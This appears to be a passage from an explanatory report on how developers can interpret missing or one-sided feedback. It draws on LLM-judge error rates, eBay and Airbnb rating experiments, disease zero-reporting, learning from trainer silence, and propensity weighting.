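Both corrections assume that a judge is equally good at judging every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails badly. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Mistral was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (d − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (d − f = 0.38).

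The judge's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that needs separate human labels for each model. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the labelled answers and the unlabelled ones. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight. In biology, the method put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

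Error rates also change when a developer replaces the judge or rewrites its instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers against an answer key. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but switching models changed the share of errors that were wrong acceptances by up to 56 percentage points. More detailed instructions lowered that share by up to 29 points. A developer who changes the model or the instructions should therefore measure d and f again.

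The 96.5% may be slightly too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so a mistake that almost all the judges shared would count as correct.

No correction works if the check never objects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while people who read them found 23 distinct defects. If d and f are both zero, the correction becomes zero divided by zero, and any defect rate is consistent with the check's results.

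In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had set the check to fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the judge's notes could not affect the result.

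## Collecting feedback so that silence can be read

The most direct way to find out what silent users think is to ask some of them. If a developer picks answers at random and asks the users who received them, the sample will include users who would have silently left satisfied or given up, and the few who would have clicked a feedback button anyway.

### Asking about a random sample

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares volunteered ratings with ratings of randomly chosen songs on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the song playing from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what LaunchCast played next. In 2006, a link took 35,786 listeners to a study that asked each of them to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. The main analysis covers 5,400 of them, all of whom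 already had at least ten ratings on record.

Four and five stars were far rarer for the random songs than for songs the same people had chosen to rate. Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings of 400 listeners to estimate how likely a song was to have a volunteered rating, depending on what the listener thought of it. They also asked participants how often they rated the songs they heard:

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a volunteered rating |
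|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

A song that a listener loved was 16 times as likely to have a rating as one the listener hated, although most people said that when they heard a song they hated, they very often rated it. Both can be true because LaunchCast tended to play songs that suited people's tastes, so they seldom heard songs they hated. This is less of a problem for chatbots, because users normally see the answers they ask for. But even a random sample of answers leaves out the questions people no longer ask because earlier answers were bad.

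The songs in the study were random but the participants weren't, since they had chosen to follow the link. To estimate the true approval rate, q, a developer has to select both the answers and the people at random. The number of replies needed for a margin of error of two percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

1.96² × q(1 − q) / 0.02²

If q is 90%, that is about 865 replies. The maximum is 2,401, when q is 50%. In the running example, where satisfied users report 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%, a million answers would produce 14,000 voluntary ratings, and 64% of them would still be approvals.

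A prompt raises both the approval-reporting rate, a, and the objection-reporting rate, b, among the people who see it. If everyone replied, the bias would disappear. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and 50% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied ones reply. The measured approval rate is then 91.8%, so the bias alone accounts for 1.8 points of the two-point margin. Reminding people who haven't replied might reduce the bias, but prompting more people won't.

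The burden on users is small. If about half of them reply, the developer needs almost 1,800 prompts, or one for every 550 answers if the chatbot gives a million. Random prompts in an ordinary chatbot would probably get a lower response rate than the requests in the genetic-analysis study described earlier, whose users had agreed to take part in research.

### Paying people to answer

Airbnb tested whether a $25 coupon would persuade more guests to leave reviews. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed the experiment, which ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't left a review about eight or nine days after a stay, Airbnb sent a reminder. For half the listings, chosen at random, the reminder also offered the coupon in exchange for a review.

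| Guest's response | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.42% | 0.62% | +48% |
| 2 stars | 0.45% | 0.76% | +69% |
| 3 stars | 1.40% | 2.84% | +103% |
| 4 stars | 6.71% | 11.35% | +69% |
| 5 stars | 15.21% | 21.49% | +41% |
| No review | 75.81% | 62.95% | −17% |

The coupon increased reviews of every kind but had the largest effect on three-star reviews, which doubled. That fits the estimates for eBay, where mildly dissatisfied traders almost never reported. Only 49% of the additional reviews gave five stars, compared with 63% of the reviews written after a reminder alone.

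Many bad stays went unreviewed even when guests were offered the coupon. Among these guests, those who left no review were more likely to have complained to Airbnb about their stay than those who left one. The coupon also appealed most to people on a budget, so the additional reviews tended to come from shorter and cheaper trips.

Fradkin and Holtz guess that the programme cost around $250,000, or about $6 for each additional review. It didn't increase the nights booked at the listings or the revenue from them. Bookings rose by about 1%, but the stays were shorter. Later guests at these listings booked about 1.4% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year than later guests at the other listings, which suggests they were slightly less satisfied.

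The results were disappointing partly because most listings didn't need the help. Among listings that eventually got a review, the median times to the first one with and without the coupon were only six days apart. Airbnb also hid a listing's star rating until it had three reviews, then rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one more honest rating rarely changed what guests saw. A developer who analyses individual ratings wouldn't lose information this way, but would still lack the opinions of the 63% who turned down $25.

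### Are prompted answers careless?

People who give feedback only because someone asked or paid them may put little thought into it. Fradkin and Holtz found some evidence of this: paid reviews tended to follow worse stays than voluntary reviews with the same number of stars. Paid reviewers were therefore more generous, even though their average rating was lower.

The Yahoo study is more reassuring. In about 1,700 cases, participants happened to be asked about a song they had already rated on LaunchCast, and the two ratings generally agreed well. But these participants had volunteered for a study about music, and they might be more careful than someone who has to click a button to close a pop-up.

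Careless answers usually distort ratings less than one-sided reporting does. Suppose every user has to give a verdict and 10% of them click at random. A true approval rate of 90% would appear as 86%, which is much closer than the 64% from voluntary clicks. Nearly two thirds of users would have to click at random for compulsory ratings to be as misleading as voluntary ones. If the careless users all clicked thumbs up instead, the measured rate would be 91%.

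Developers can estimate how often people answer carelessly by including questions with an obvious answer. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) put such questions to the respondents they had recruited through a paid survey site and discarded the responses of those who failed. A form for paid raters could occasionally include a plainly broken answer. An "I can't tell" option would also help, because raters with no opinion could say so instead of guessing.

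Making questions compulsory does little about people who never open the form. Airbnb required guests' reviews to include an overall rating and some text, and more than 99.9% did (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021, *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*). Guests using a desktop browser could skip the more detailed ratings, but these were missing from only 5.5% of reviews. By contrast, 31% of guests left no review at all (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020, *Tit for Tat?*).

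### Reporting that there is nothing to report

Health authorities have a similar problem with rare diseases. If a hospital reports no cases of polio, it may have had none, or its staff may not have looked. Many countries therefore use zero reporting, which requires hospitals to send in a form even when they have found no cases.

In Spain, 191 hospitals monitor for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs that can be a sign of polio. *Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* describes how staff who find no cases in a month send a form to the national epidemiology centre within the first seven days of the next month. The centre tracks how many forms arrive and how many are on time, and uses both figures to measure how well the monitoring works.

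Zero reporting also suits systems that otherwise record only problems. In a pilot project in Philippine jails, nurses had to report any cluster of illness within 24 hours. The organisers added a weekly report for jails with nothing to report, to confirm that no outbreak had gone unreported (*Establishing an early warning surveillance system in jails in Calabarzon, the Philippines*).

Compliance is often high but rarely complete. In Uganda in 2009, health facilities sent an average of 88% of their weekly disease reports over four weeks, and 73% arrived on time, though in the worst district only 52% arrived at all (*Assessment of core capacities for the International Health Regulations (IHR[2005])*). Sierra Leone's health ministry treats a rate below 80% as too low. *Revitalization of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sierra Leone* explains that the ministry uses missing reports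 to identify silent facilities and follows up with them. A missing report is useful there because officials know which facilities should have sent one.

These rates measure whether forms arrive, but not whether anyone looked for cases first. A nurse who writes "zero" every Friday out of habit gets the same score as one who checks every bed. Lebanon tries to prevent this by making a specific person at each hospital responsible for searching the wards before filling in the weekly form. The form also records that person's name (*Converting the existing disease surveillance from a paper-based to an electronic-based system*).

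The World Health Organization has another check for polio, which uses the fact that other illnesses also cause acute flaccid paralysis. A country with adequate surveillance should find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If it finds fewer, its reports of zero polio cases aren't convincing. Developers can test AI critics and paid raters in a similar way by mixing in outputs with known faults. If a critic or rater reports "no fault found" for those outputs too, the same report on other outputs provides little information.

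Clinical trial registers deal with silence by recording each trial before anyone knows its result. Readers can then see that a result is missing, which readers of the antidepressant journals couldn't. But registration doesn't guarantee that the result will appear. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials legally required to post results on the main US register, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had posted results, whether on time or late.

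For an AI critic, the equivalent of registration is a log entry made before each review. The critic's report should list the files it examined and include a required verdict of "fault found", "no fault found" or "could not check". If a log entry has no matching verdict, the review crashed or ran out of time. These records help the developer interpret an empty list of faults, but they don't make the critic better at finding faults.

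Requiring a verdict doesn't prevent false alarms, as Llama 3.1 8B's results on mathematical solutions showed. None of the experiments described earlier compared the same critic with and without this requirement.

Forms for comparing two answers also need an explicit judgment of quality. In 2023, ChatGPT users who requested a second version of an answer could rate it as better, worse or the same. Someone who chose "the same" might have found both versions excellent or both useless. Also asking whether either answer was good enough would distinguish these cases. It would also record objections to both answers, which Kirk and colleagues found most paired comparisons leave out.

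### Making it safer and easier to object

Until May 2008, when eBay limited sellers to leaving positive ratings, they could punish buyers for complaining by rating them badly. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined sales of electronics in which the buyer left a rating first. Sellers gave a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time when the buyer had done so, but only 0.04% of the time when the buyer's rating was positive. eBay changed the rule because it believed that fear of retaliation was keeping buyers from being honest.

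The share of negative ratings from buyers fell by half, although the change should have raised b and produced more objections. Formal disputes also fell, by 17%, so buyers probably did have fewer bad experiences. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan argue that the worst sellers left or lost business once they could no longer intimidate buyers, and that other sellers improved their service, which would raise q.

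It is less clear that b rose too. If disputes are a reasonable guide to the number of bad experiences, negative ratings fell much further than the change in bad experiences would explain, and unhappy buyers may even have become less likely to leave one. Buyers also rated a smaller share of purchases, 62% compared with 68% before. Sellers had previously encouraged buyers to leave a positive rating and given one in return. After eBay removed the threat, many sellers rated first, which gave buyers less reason to respond, even when they were satisfied.

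Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, avoided part of this problem by using eBay's anonymous ratings. Since 2007, buyers could also rate sellers anonymously on details such as shipping speed, and the 2008 change did not alter that system. These ratings rose significantly for the roughly 15,000 sellers in the study. Unlike Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving, so they concluded that sellers had improved. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan respond that the sample contained too many established sellers, who were unlikely to leave. Both teams conclude that buyers had better experiences.

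A developer who redesigns a feedback button faces the same difficulty, because the new design may change how often people report as well as what they think. The developer can tell the two apart by keeping a second measure, such as a small random survey, unchanged during the redesign.

Airbnb removed the threat of retaliation in another way. Guests and hosts could originally read each other's reviews before writing their own. In an experiment, Airbnb hid some reviews until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. Holtz and Fradkin report that reviews with negative text became 12% more common from guests and 17% more common from hosts. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, because guests could no longer use them to get back at a critical host. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%.

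Curiosity about the hidden reviews also led more people to write their own. Guests wrote 2% more reviews and hosts wrote 10% more. But Fradkin and colleagues found that the more honest reviews didn't reduce adverse selection, in which bad hosts or guests remain on the site because others can't identify them.

A chatbot can't retaliate, but its users may still be cautious about rating it. OpenAI may train on a whole conversation once someone rates part of it, so a person who has discussed an illness with ChatGPT has a reason to avoid both rating buttons. If users could send a rating without sharing the conversation, a and b might both rise, but the developer would learn less from each report. For paid raters and AI judges, the closest equivalent of Airbnb's hidden reviews is to hide the others' verdicts from each one until it has given its own.

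Reducing effort may matter more for chatbots. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29% had typed a comment in the feedback box. Of those who had used any of the feedback features, 95% found them easy. Of those who hadn't, 35% said they didn't know the features existed, which was the most common reason. Making the buttons more visible might therefore increase reporting more than simplifying them would.

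The survey didn't test that, and its respondents weren't typical. More than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so about half the time or more when using ChatGPT, whereas users of other chatbots rate only a tiny share of answers.

The effort of giving feedback can also make reporting more one-sided. By May 2024, clicking thumbs down in ChatGPT brought up a list of possible complaints. If clicking thumbs up doesn't bring up a similar list, objecting takes more work than approving, and people may learn not to bother. A developer can reduce this effect by recording the click immediately and making any further questions optional.

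### Counting silence against the seller

A company that can't get people to report can still change how it scores their silence. Nosko and Tadelis's "effective percent positive" score for eBay sellers counts unrated sales against them. A seller with 60 positive ratings and one negative rating from 100 sales has an ordinary percentage of 98% and an effective one of 60%.

The effective score equals qa. At the reporting rates that Dellarocas and Wood estimated, sellers who satisfy 90% and 80% of buyers have ordinary scores only one percentage point apart but effective scores of 61% and 54%, a difference that is much easier to notice.

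Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers were more likely to return to eBay after buying from a seller with a high effective score. In Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan's data, buyers who neither left a rating nor filed a dispute were the least likely to purchase anything in the next six months, which also suggests that silence on eBay is a bad sign. Some of them may have been occasional shoppers with little interest in rating or disputing. When eBay used the effective score in its search ranking, however, the gain in returning buyers was small.

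The score is easy to calculate, but it can be unfair. A seller whose customers rarely leave ratings looks worse than an equally good one whose customers often do, and a seller can raise the score by pestering satisfied buyers for ratings. The score is also hard to compare over time. When the share of purchases that buyers rated fell from 68% to 62% after the 2008 change, effective scores would have dropped even for sellers whose service was as good as before.

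These drawbacks outweigh the benefits for thumbs buttons, because so few satisfied users click them that a slightly friendlier closing line could put a worse answer ahead of a better one. The method is better suited to tools whose users report most of the time, such as the system for genetic analysis, or to paid raters who must open every item. When most satisfied people report, a missing report is a reason to recheck the output.

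## Inferring what a particular person's silence means

eBay's effective score counts every buyer's silence against the seller, but people differ in what they bother to report. One dog trainer gives a treat for every success and ignores failures, so when this trainer does nothing, the dog has probably made a mistake. Another says "no" after every mistake and nothing after a success, so silence probably means that the dog got it right. A learner that knows its trainer's habits can learn from silence in both cases.

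In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built this idea into two algorithms and tested them in an online game. Every two seconds a rat ran in from one of 12 points around a field, and a cartoon dog in the centre ran up, down, left or right. Participants taught the dog to run towards the rat by rewarding it (an approval), punishing it (an objection) or doing nothing.

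### Four kinds of trainer

Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions by whether the participant responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves, and to more than half of its wrong ones:

| Strategy | Responds to most correct moves | Responds to most wrong moves | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 | 59 |
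| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 | 10 |

In the volunteers' sessions, silence more often meant that the dog had gone the wrong way. Only 10 of the 746 sessions fit a punishment-focused trainer, who complains when unhappy and otherwise keeps quiet, as people are commonly thought to do.

But many of the volunteers were dog trainers. Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers partly through two online dog-training communities, one of which promoted teaching by reward. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused.

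The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and 86% of their sessions were balanced. They earned a bonus if the dog learned at least 90% of the task. Loftin, Peng and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the bonus may have affected the workers' strategies. The count also leaves out sessions in which the dog learned less than half the task, which may have removed some workers who rarely responded.

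Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but this difference could also be due to chance.

### How the same silence can raise or lower a belief

The researchers describe each trainer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the trainer misjudges a move. The other two are the chances that the trainer stays silent about a move they consider correct (μ<sup>+</sup>) or wrong (μ<sup>−</sup>). In the notation used here, μ<sup>+</sup> is 1 − a and μ<sup>−</sup> is 1 − b. The chance of silence is therefore:

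after a correct move: (1 − ε)(1 − a) + ε(1 − b)

after a wrong move: ε(1 − a) + (1 − ε)(1 − b)

The first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), needs all three numbers in advance. For each of the 12 points, it stores the probability that each direction is the correct one, starting at 25%. Each round has four steps:

1. A rat appears, and the dog runs in the direction with the highest probability for that point.
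2. The trainer rewards the dog, punishes it or does nothing.
3. For each direction, the algorithm calculates how likely that response would be if that direction were correct, and multiplies the direction's probability by the result.
4. It rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the dog runs left, the trainer does nothing, and the error rate is 5%. A reward-focused trainer might respond to 90% of the moves they consider correct and 10% of those they consider wrong. If left is correct, the chance of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 14%. If another direction is correct, it is 86%. Multiplying these by each direction's starting probability of 25% gives 0.035 for left and 0.215 for each of the others. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 lowers left to 5% and raises each of the others to about 32%.

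For a punishment-focused trainer, with the two reporting rates swapped, the same silence raises left to 67%. This table shows the probability that left is correct after each possible response, with a balanced trainer responding to 90% of all moves:

| Response | Reward-focused trainer | Balanced trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| Reward | 86% | 86% | 86% |
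| Punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A reward-focused trainer's silence is almost as strong a signal as a punishment. Rewards and punishments have the same effect in every column, so if SABL assumes the wrong trainer strategy, it misinterprets only silence. If trainers made no errors, the first row would follow from the earlier formula for the chance that a silent user was satisfied, with q starting at 25%.

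### Learning the trainer's habits

The second algorithm, Inferring-SABL (I-SABL), estimates a and b during training. If a trainer has repeatedly rewarded the dog for running left when the rat comes from a certain point, left is almost certainly correct there. The algorithm can then check how often the trainer rewards correct moves at that point and punishes wrong ones. If 18 of 20 correct moves drew a reward but only 1 of 10 wrong moves drew a punishment, the trainer is reward-focused. Silence at less familiar points then probably means the dog went the wrong way.

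I-SABL makes this inference for all 12 points together. It starts with a random guess at the correct directions and treats all combinations of a and b as equally likely. It calculates which combinations would best explain the trainer's responses if the guess were right, uses them to choose better directions, and repeats both steps until the directions stop changing. At each point, it chooses the direction with the highest score:

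α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α is positive. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems to stay silent mostly after wrong moves, positive if mostly after correct ones, and close to zero for a balanced trainer.

Counts of approvals and objections alone can't determine q, a and b, but I-SABL has more information. The dog faces the same 12 situations repeatedly, each has one right answer, and a few rewards or punishments are enough to identify it. The method also assumes that a trainer's reporting rates are the same in every situation.

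Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test what happens when the assumed strategy is wrong. The learner moved around a grid and had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer had in mind. This is the average number of steps it took:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
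| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

SABL does very badly when it assumes the opposite of the trainer's actual strategy. If the trainer is reward-focused and SABL assumes a punishment-focused one, it counts every ignored mistake as a success. Assuming a balanced trainer is safer, but learning is slow because SABL then gets no information from silence. I-SABL's performance came fairly close to that of SABL with the correct assumption, though these trainers followed the model exactly.

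I-SABL needed about 15 explicit responses from the punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. A punishment-focused trainer responds less often as the learner improves, and I-SABL can treat the silence as approval.

### Learning speed with real trainers

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that score a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the move with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other scored it as 0. With SABL, the dog learned the right direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others. But SABL assumed a balanced trainer here, so its advantage came from how it used rewards and punishments, not from reading silence.

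The second study tests the reading of silence by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. The dog learned all 12 points in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer moves to learn them all. The two reached half and three quarters of the points about equally fast, probably because I-SABL needs some explicit responses before it can infer the strategy.

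This study was small and unusually favourable to I-SABL. Only 26 people completed a session, and most had trained dogs. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, the first paper on the method, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues say they recruited only from dog-training forums. The later paper says the recruiting sources were the same as in the first study, but that only four participants had no training experience. At the start, 75% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 44% in the first study.

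People like the paid workers would leave fewer silences to interpret, so I-SABL would probably help less. Loftin and colleagues argue that it would do little harm, because it performed about as well as SABL with balanced simulated trainers. They compared learning speeds only among the volunteers.

Trainers can also change their habits. In the first study, about 15% of sessions fell into a different category in the second half than in the first. One participant rewarded every correct move at the beginning but only some of them once the dog had improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a similar strategy, called "diminishing returns", in which the trainer gradually stops praising good actions as the learner adopts them. This saves effort but could cause errors in SABL and I-SABL, which assume that a and b are fixed. With the reward-focused rates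 in the example, two silences outweigh one reward, so the dog could abandon a correct move because its trainer had stopped rewarding that move.

### Policy Shaping and uncertain teaching styles

Policy Shaping, an earlier method by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoids misreading silence by ignoring it. If C is the chance that a teacher's label is right, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the chance that the action is good is:

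C<sup>Δ</sup> / (C<sup>Δ</sup> + (1 − C)<sup>Δ</sup>)

If C is 80% and Δ is 2, the chance is 94%, and any later silence from the teacher doesn't change it. However, the method needs frequent labels. When a simulated teacher responded to only 10% of actions in two simple video games, the learner did about as well as one that had no teacher and learned from the game's score alone.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to judge moves in videos of the game Pac-Man. The participants stayed silent on 30% of the moves. Counting silence as approval trained a better player than counting it as objection, even when the researchers had told participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

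This doesn't show that people use silence to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random, and labelling every move good also worked better than labelling every move bad. Approval is the safer guess when most moves are good, as with missing votes on a panel. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that future systems could interpret silence differently for each teacher.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, apply a similar idea to teaching by example. In one simulation, a person points to a short screw, and a robot has to work out the longest length that counts as short. Some people choose a screw close to the limit, while others choose any short screw. The robot stores probabilities for every combination of limit and teaching style and updates them all after each example.

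Losey and O'Malley's robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone taught the same way. It came close to a robot that knew each person's style, even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each style was. Losey and O'Malley tested only simulated people, and the robot learned from their examples, not from silence. But they suggest giving old evidence less weight when a person's style may change, which might help I-SABL with trainers who gradually stop giving praise.

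### Could it work for chatbot users?

No published system appears to learn what each chatbot user's silence means, though some come close. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 paid workers use rewards and punishments to teach a virtual dog to follow written commands, such as "move the red bag to the blue room". The dog learned the right behaviour in 90% of tasks. But the system's statistical model of language was much simpler than those behind today's chatbots, and the study didn't compare the method with one that ignored silence.

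Systems built on modern language models tend to apply the same rule to every user. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instructs a model to classify users' replies as positive or negative, and to lean towards negative if a reply sounds neutral. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small shopping assistant every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to like. A separate model judged the users' reactions and treated silence as unclear, so the assistant learned nothing from it.

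An early version of that judge mistook polite thanks for approval, and the assistant's performance collapsed in three of five runs. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept the assistant's performance close to that of one trained on true outcomes in four of five runs. But because it ignored unclear reactions, it accepted few examples, and by day 60 the assistant was no better than one that judged its own work.

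Recommender researchers have gone further in learning each user's habits. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. The paper's method identifies reactions that depend strongly on which item a user saw. It separated the two groups in a simulation of 100 users, half of whom gave words the opposite of their usual meaning.

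Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend this approach to multi-step conversations, using chatbots as a motivating example. On a dataset of about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, their system reached 95% of the maximum reward. However, both methods assume that a given user's reaction always reveals whether they were satisfied. A chatbot user's silence can't reveal that, because both satisfied and dissatisfied users usually stay silent.

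SABL doesn't need that assumption, but its formulas show how weak the evidence from such silence is. With an error rate of 5%, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 19. If a user reports 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, it takes about 80 silences about the same kind of answer to raise the odds as much. For the reward-focused dog trainer, by contrast, two silences more than cancel a reward.

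Learning one user's reporting rates would also take a lot of data. Estimating a at 1% to within half a point, and b at 5% to within 2.5 points, would require about 3,000 answers if 90% of them satisfied the user. At ten answers a day, this would take about ten months, and the user's habits would have to stay the same throughout. The developer would also need another source, such as a survey, to know which of those answers had satisfied the user.

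The approach is more practical for paid raters, because they respond often and a developer can check their work by mixing in outputs of known quality. With 50 good outputs and 50 faulty ones, a developer could measure how often a rater reports approval of good outputs and how often they report faults in faulty ones, each to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to tell a rater who mostly reports approval from one who mostly reports faults.

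## Statistical corrections for missing feedback

A developer who knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied users each leave feedback can correct the resulting bias with simple arithmetic. But the feedback alone doesn't reveal those rates, so every statistical correction relies on some fact or assumption from outside the feedback data.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The propensity of a report is the chance that a person with a given opinion will make it. Inverse propensity weighting counts each report 1/propensity times, so that it also represents similar people who stayed silent. If satisfied users report 1% of the time, each approval stands for 100 satisfied users:

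estimated q = (approvals / a) / number of answers

In the running example, 10,000 answers draw 90 approvals and 50 objections, where a is 1% and b is 5%. Dividing each count by its rate gives 9,000 satisfied users and 1,000 dissatisfied ones, so the estimate is 90% satisfied, which is correct.

This version is sensitive to chance. Another 10,000 answers might easily draw 80 approvals, and the estimate would fall to 80%. A self-normalised version divides by the total weight of all the reports instead of the number of answers:

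estimated q = (approvals / a) / (approvals / a + objections / b)

In this example, it cuts the margin of error from about 19 percentage points to about 3.

Both versions go wrong if the developer misjudges a:

| Assumed a | Assumed b | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Simple estimate of q | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
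| 0.5% | 5% | 18,000 | 1,000 | 180% | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 4,500 | 1,000 | 45% | 82% |
| 1.8% | 1% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |

The developer can catch some mistakes by checking whether the estimated numbers of users add up to 10,000. In the second row they add up to 19,000, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. But the last row passes the check even though its estimate is 40 points too low.

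When most users are satisfied, knowing b is more useful than knowing a. A developer who knows only b can estimate that 50/0.05, or 1,000, users were dissatisfied and subtract them from the total. If the developer assumes half or double the true b, the estimated share of satisfied users is 80% or 95%. Making the same mistakes about a, and using only a, gives 180% or 45%.

### Weighting ratings of films, songs and coats

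Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied weighting to recommender systems. They wanted to know how far a system's predicted ratings were from people's real opinions, including opinions of items that people hadn't rated. Their estimate divides the error on each known rating by its propensity:

estimated average error = sum of (error / propensity) over the known ratings / number of user–item pairs

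They tested it on ratings of 1,683 films by 944 people. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings and treated the completed table as the truth. They then hid about 95% of it, making a one-star rating 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a four- or five-star one.

One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. But the visible ratings included so few one-star films that the unweighted errors calculated from them were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better. The weighted errors matched the true ones on average.

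In that test, the researchers knew the propensities because they had chosen them. For volunteered song ratings on Yahoo's LaunchCast, they had to estimate them:

propensity of a rating = (its share of volunteered ratings × share of songs rated) / its share of all opinions

Volunteered ratings can't supply the share of all opinions, so Schnabel and colleagues estimated it from about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs, 5% of such ratings in the dataset. On the other 95%, a recommender trained with the weights had a mean squared error of 0.99, compared with 1.89 without them.

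The gain was smaller in a simulated coat shop, where 290 paid workers each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The researchers estimated propensities from facts such as the worker's age and the type of coat, without using the random ratings. Weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. These propensities didn't depend directly on what the worker thought of the coat, which may explain the smaller gain, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

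Propensities don't have to be perfect. In further tests on the film data, estimates of recommender quality were never worse with weighting than without it, even when the propensities came from very small random samples. Very low propensities can still make estimates unstable, because one rating may then count thousands of times. Schnabel and colleagues note that it can be better to overestimate such propensities slightly, accepting some bias for more stability. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) found that correcting systematic errors in estimated propensities made recommendations more accurate.

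A developer can use the same formula for a chatbot. If 90% of randomly surveyed users are satisfied, a is 64.3% × 1.4% / 90%, or 1%. Weighting the chatbot's 140 reports with the resulting rates just gives 90% again, but the rates become useful when the developer applies them to something the survey didn't cover, such as a later month or a topic that few respondents had asked about.

### Doubly robust estimation

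Doubly robust estimation, which goes back to work by James Robins and colleagues in the 1990s, combines weighting with a prediction for every answer. It starts from the predictions and uses the reports to correct them:

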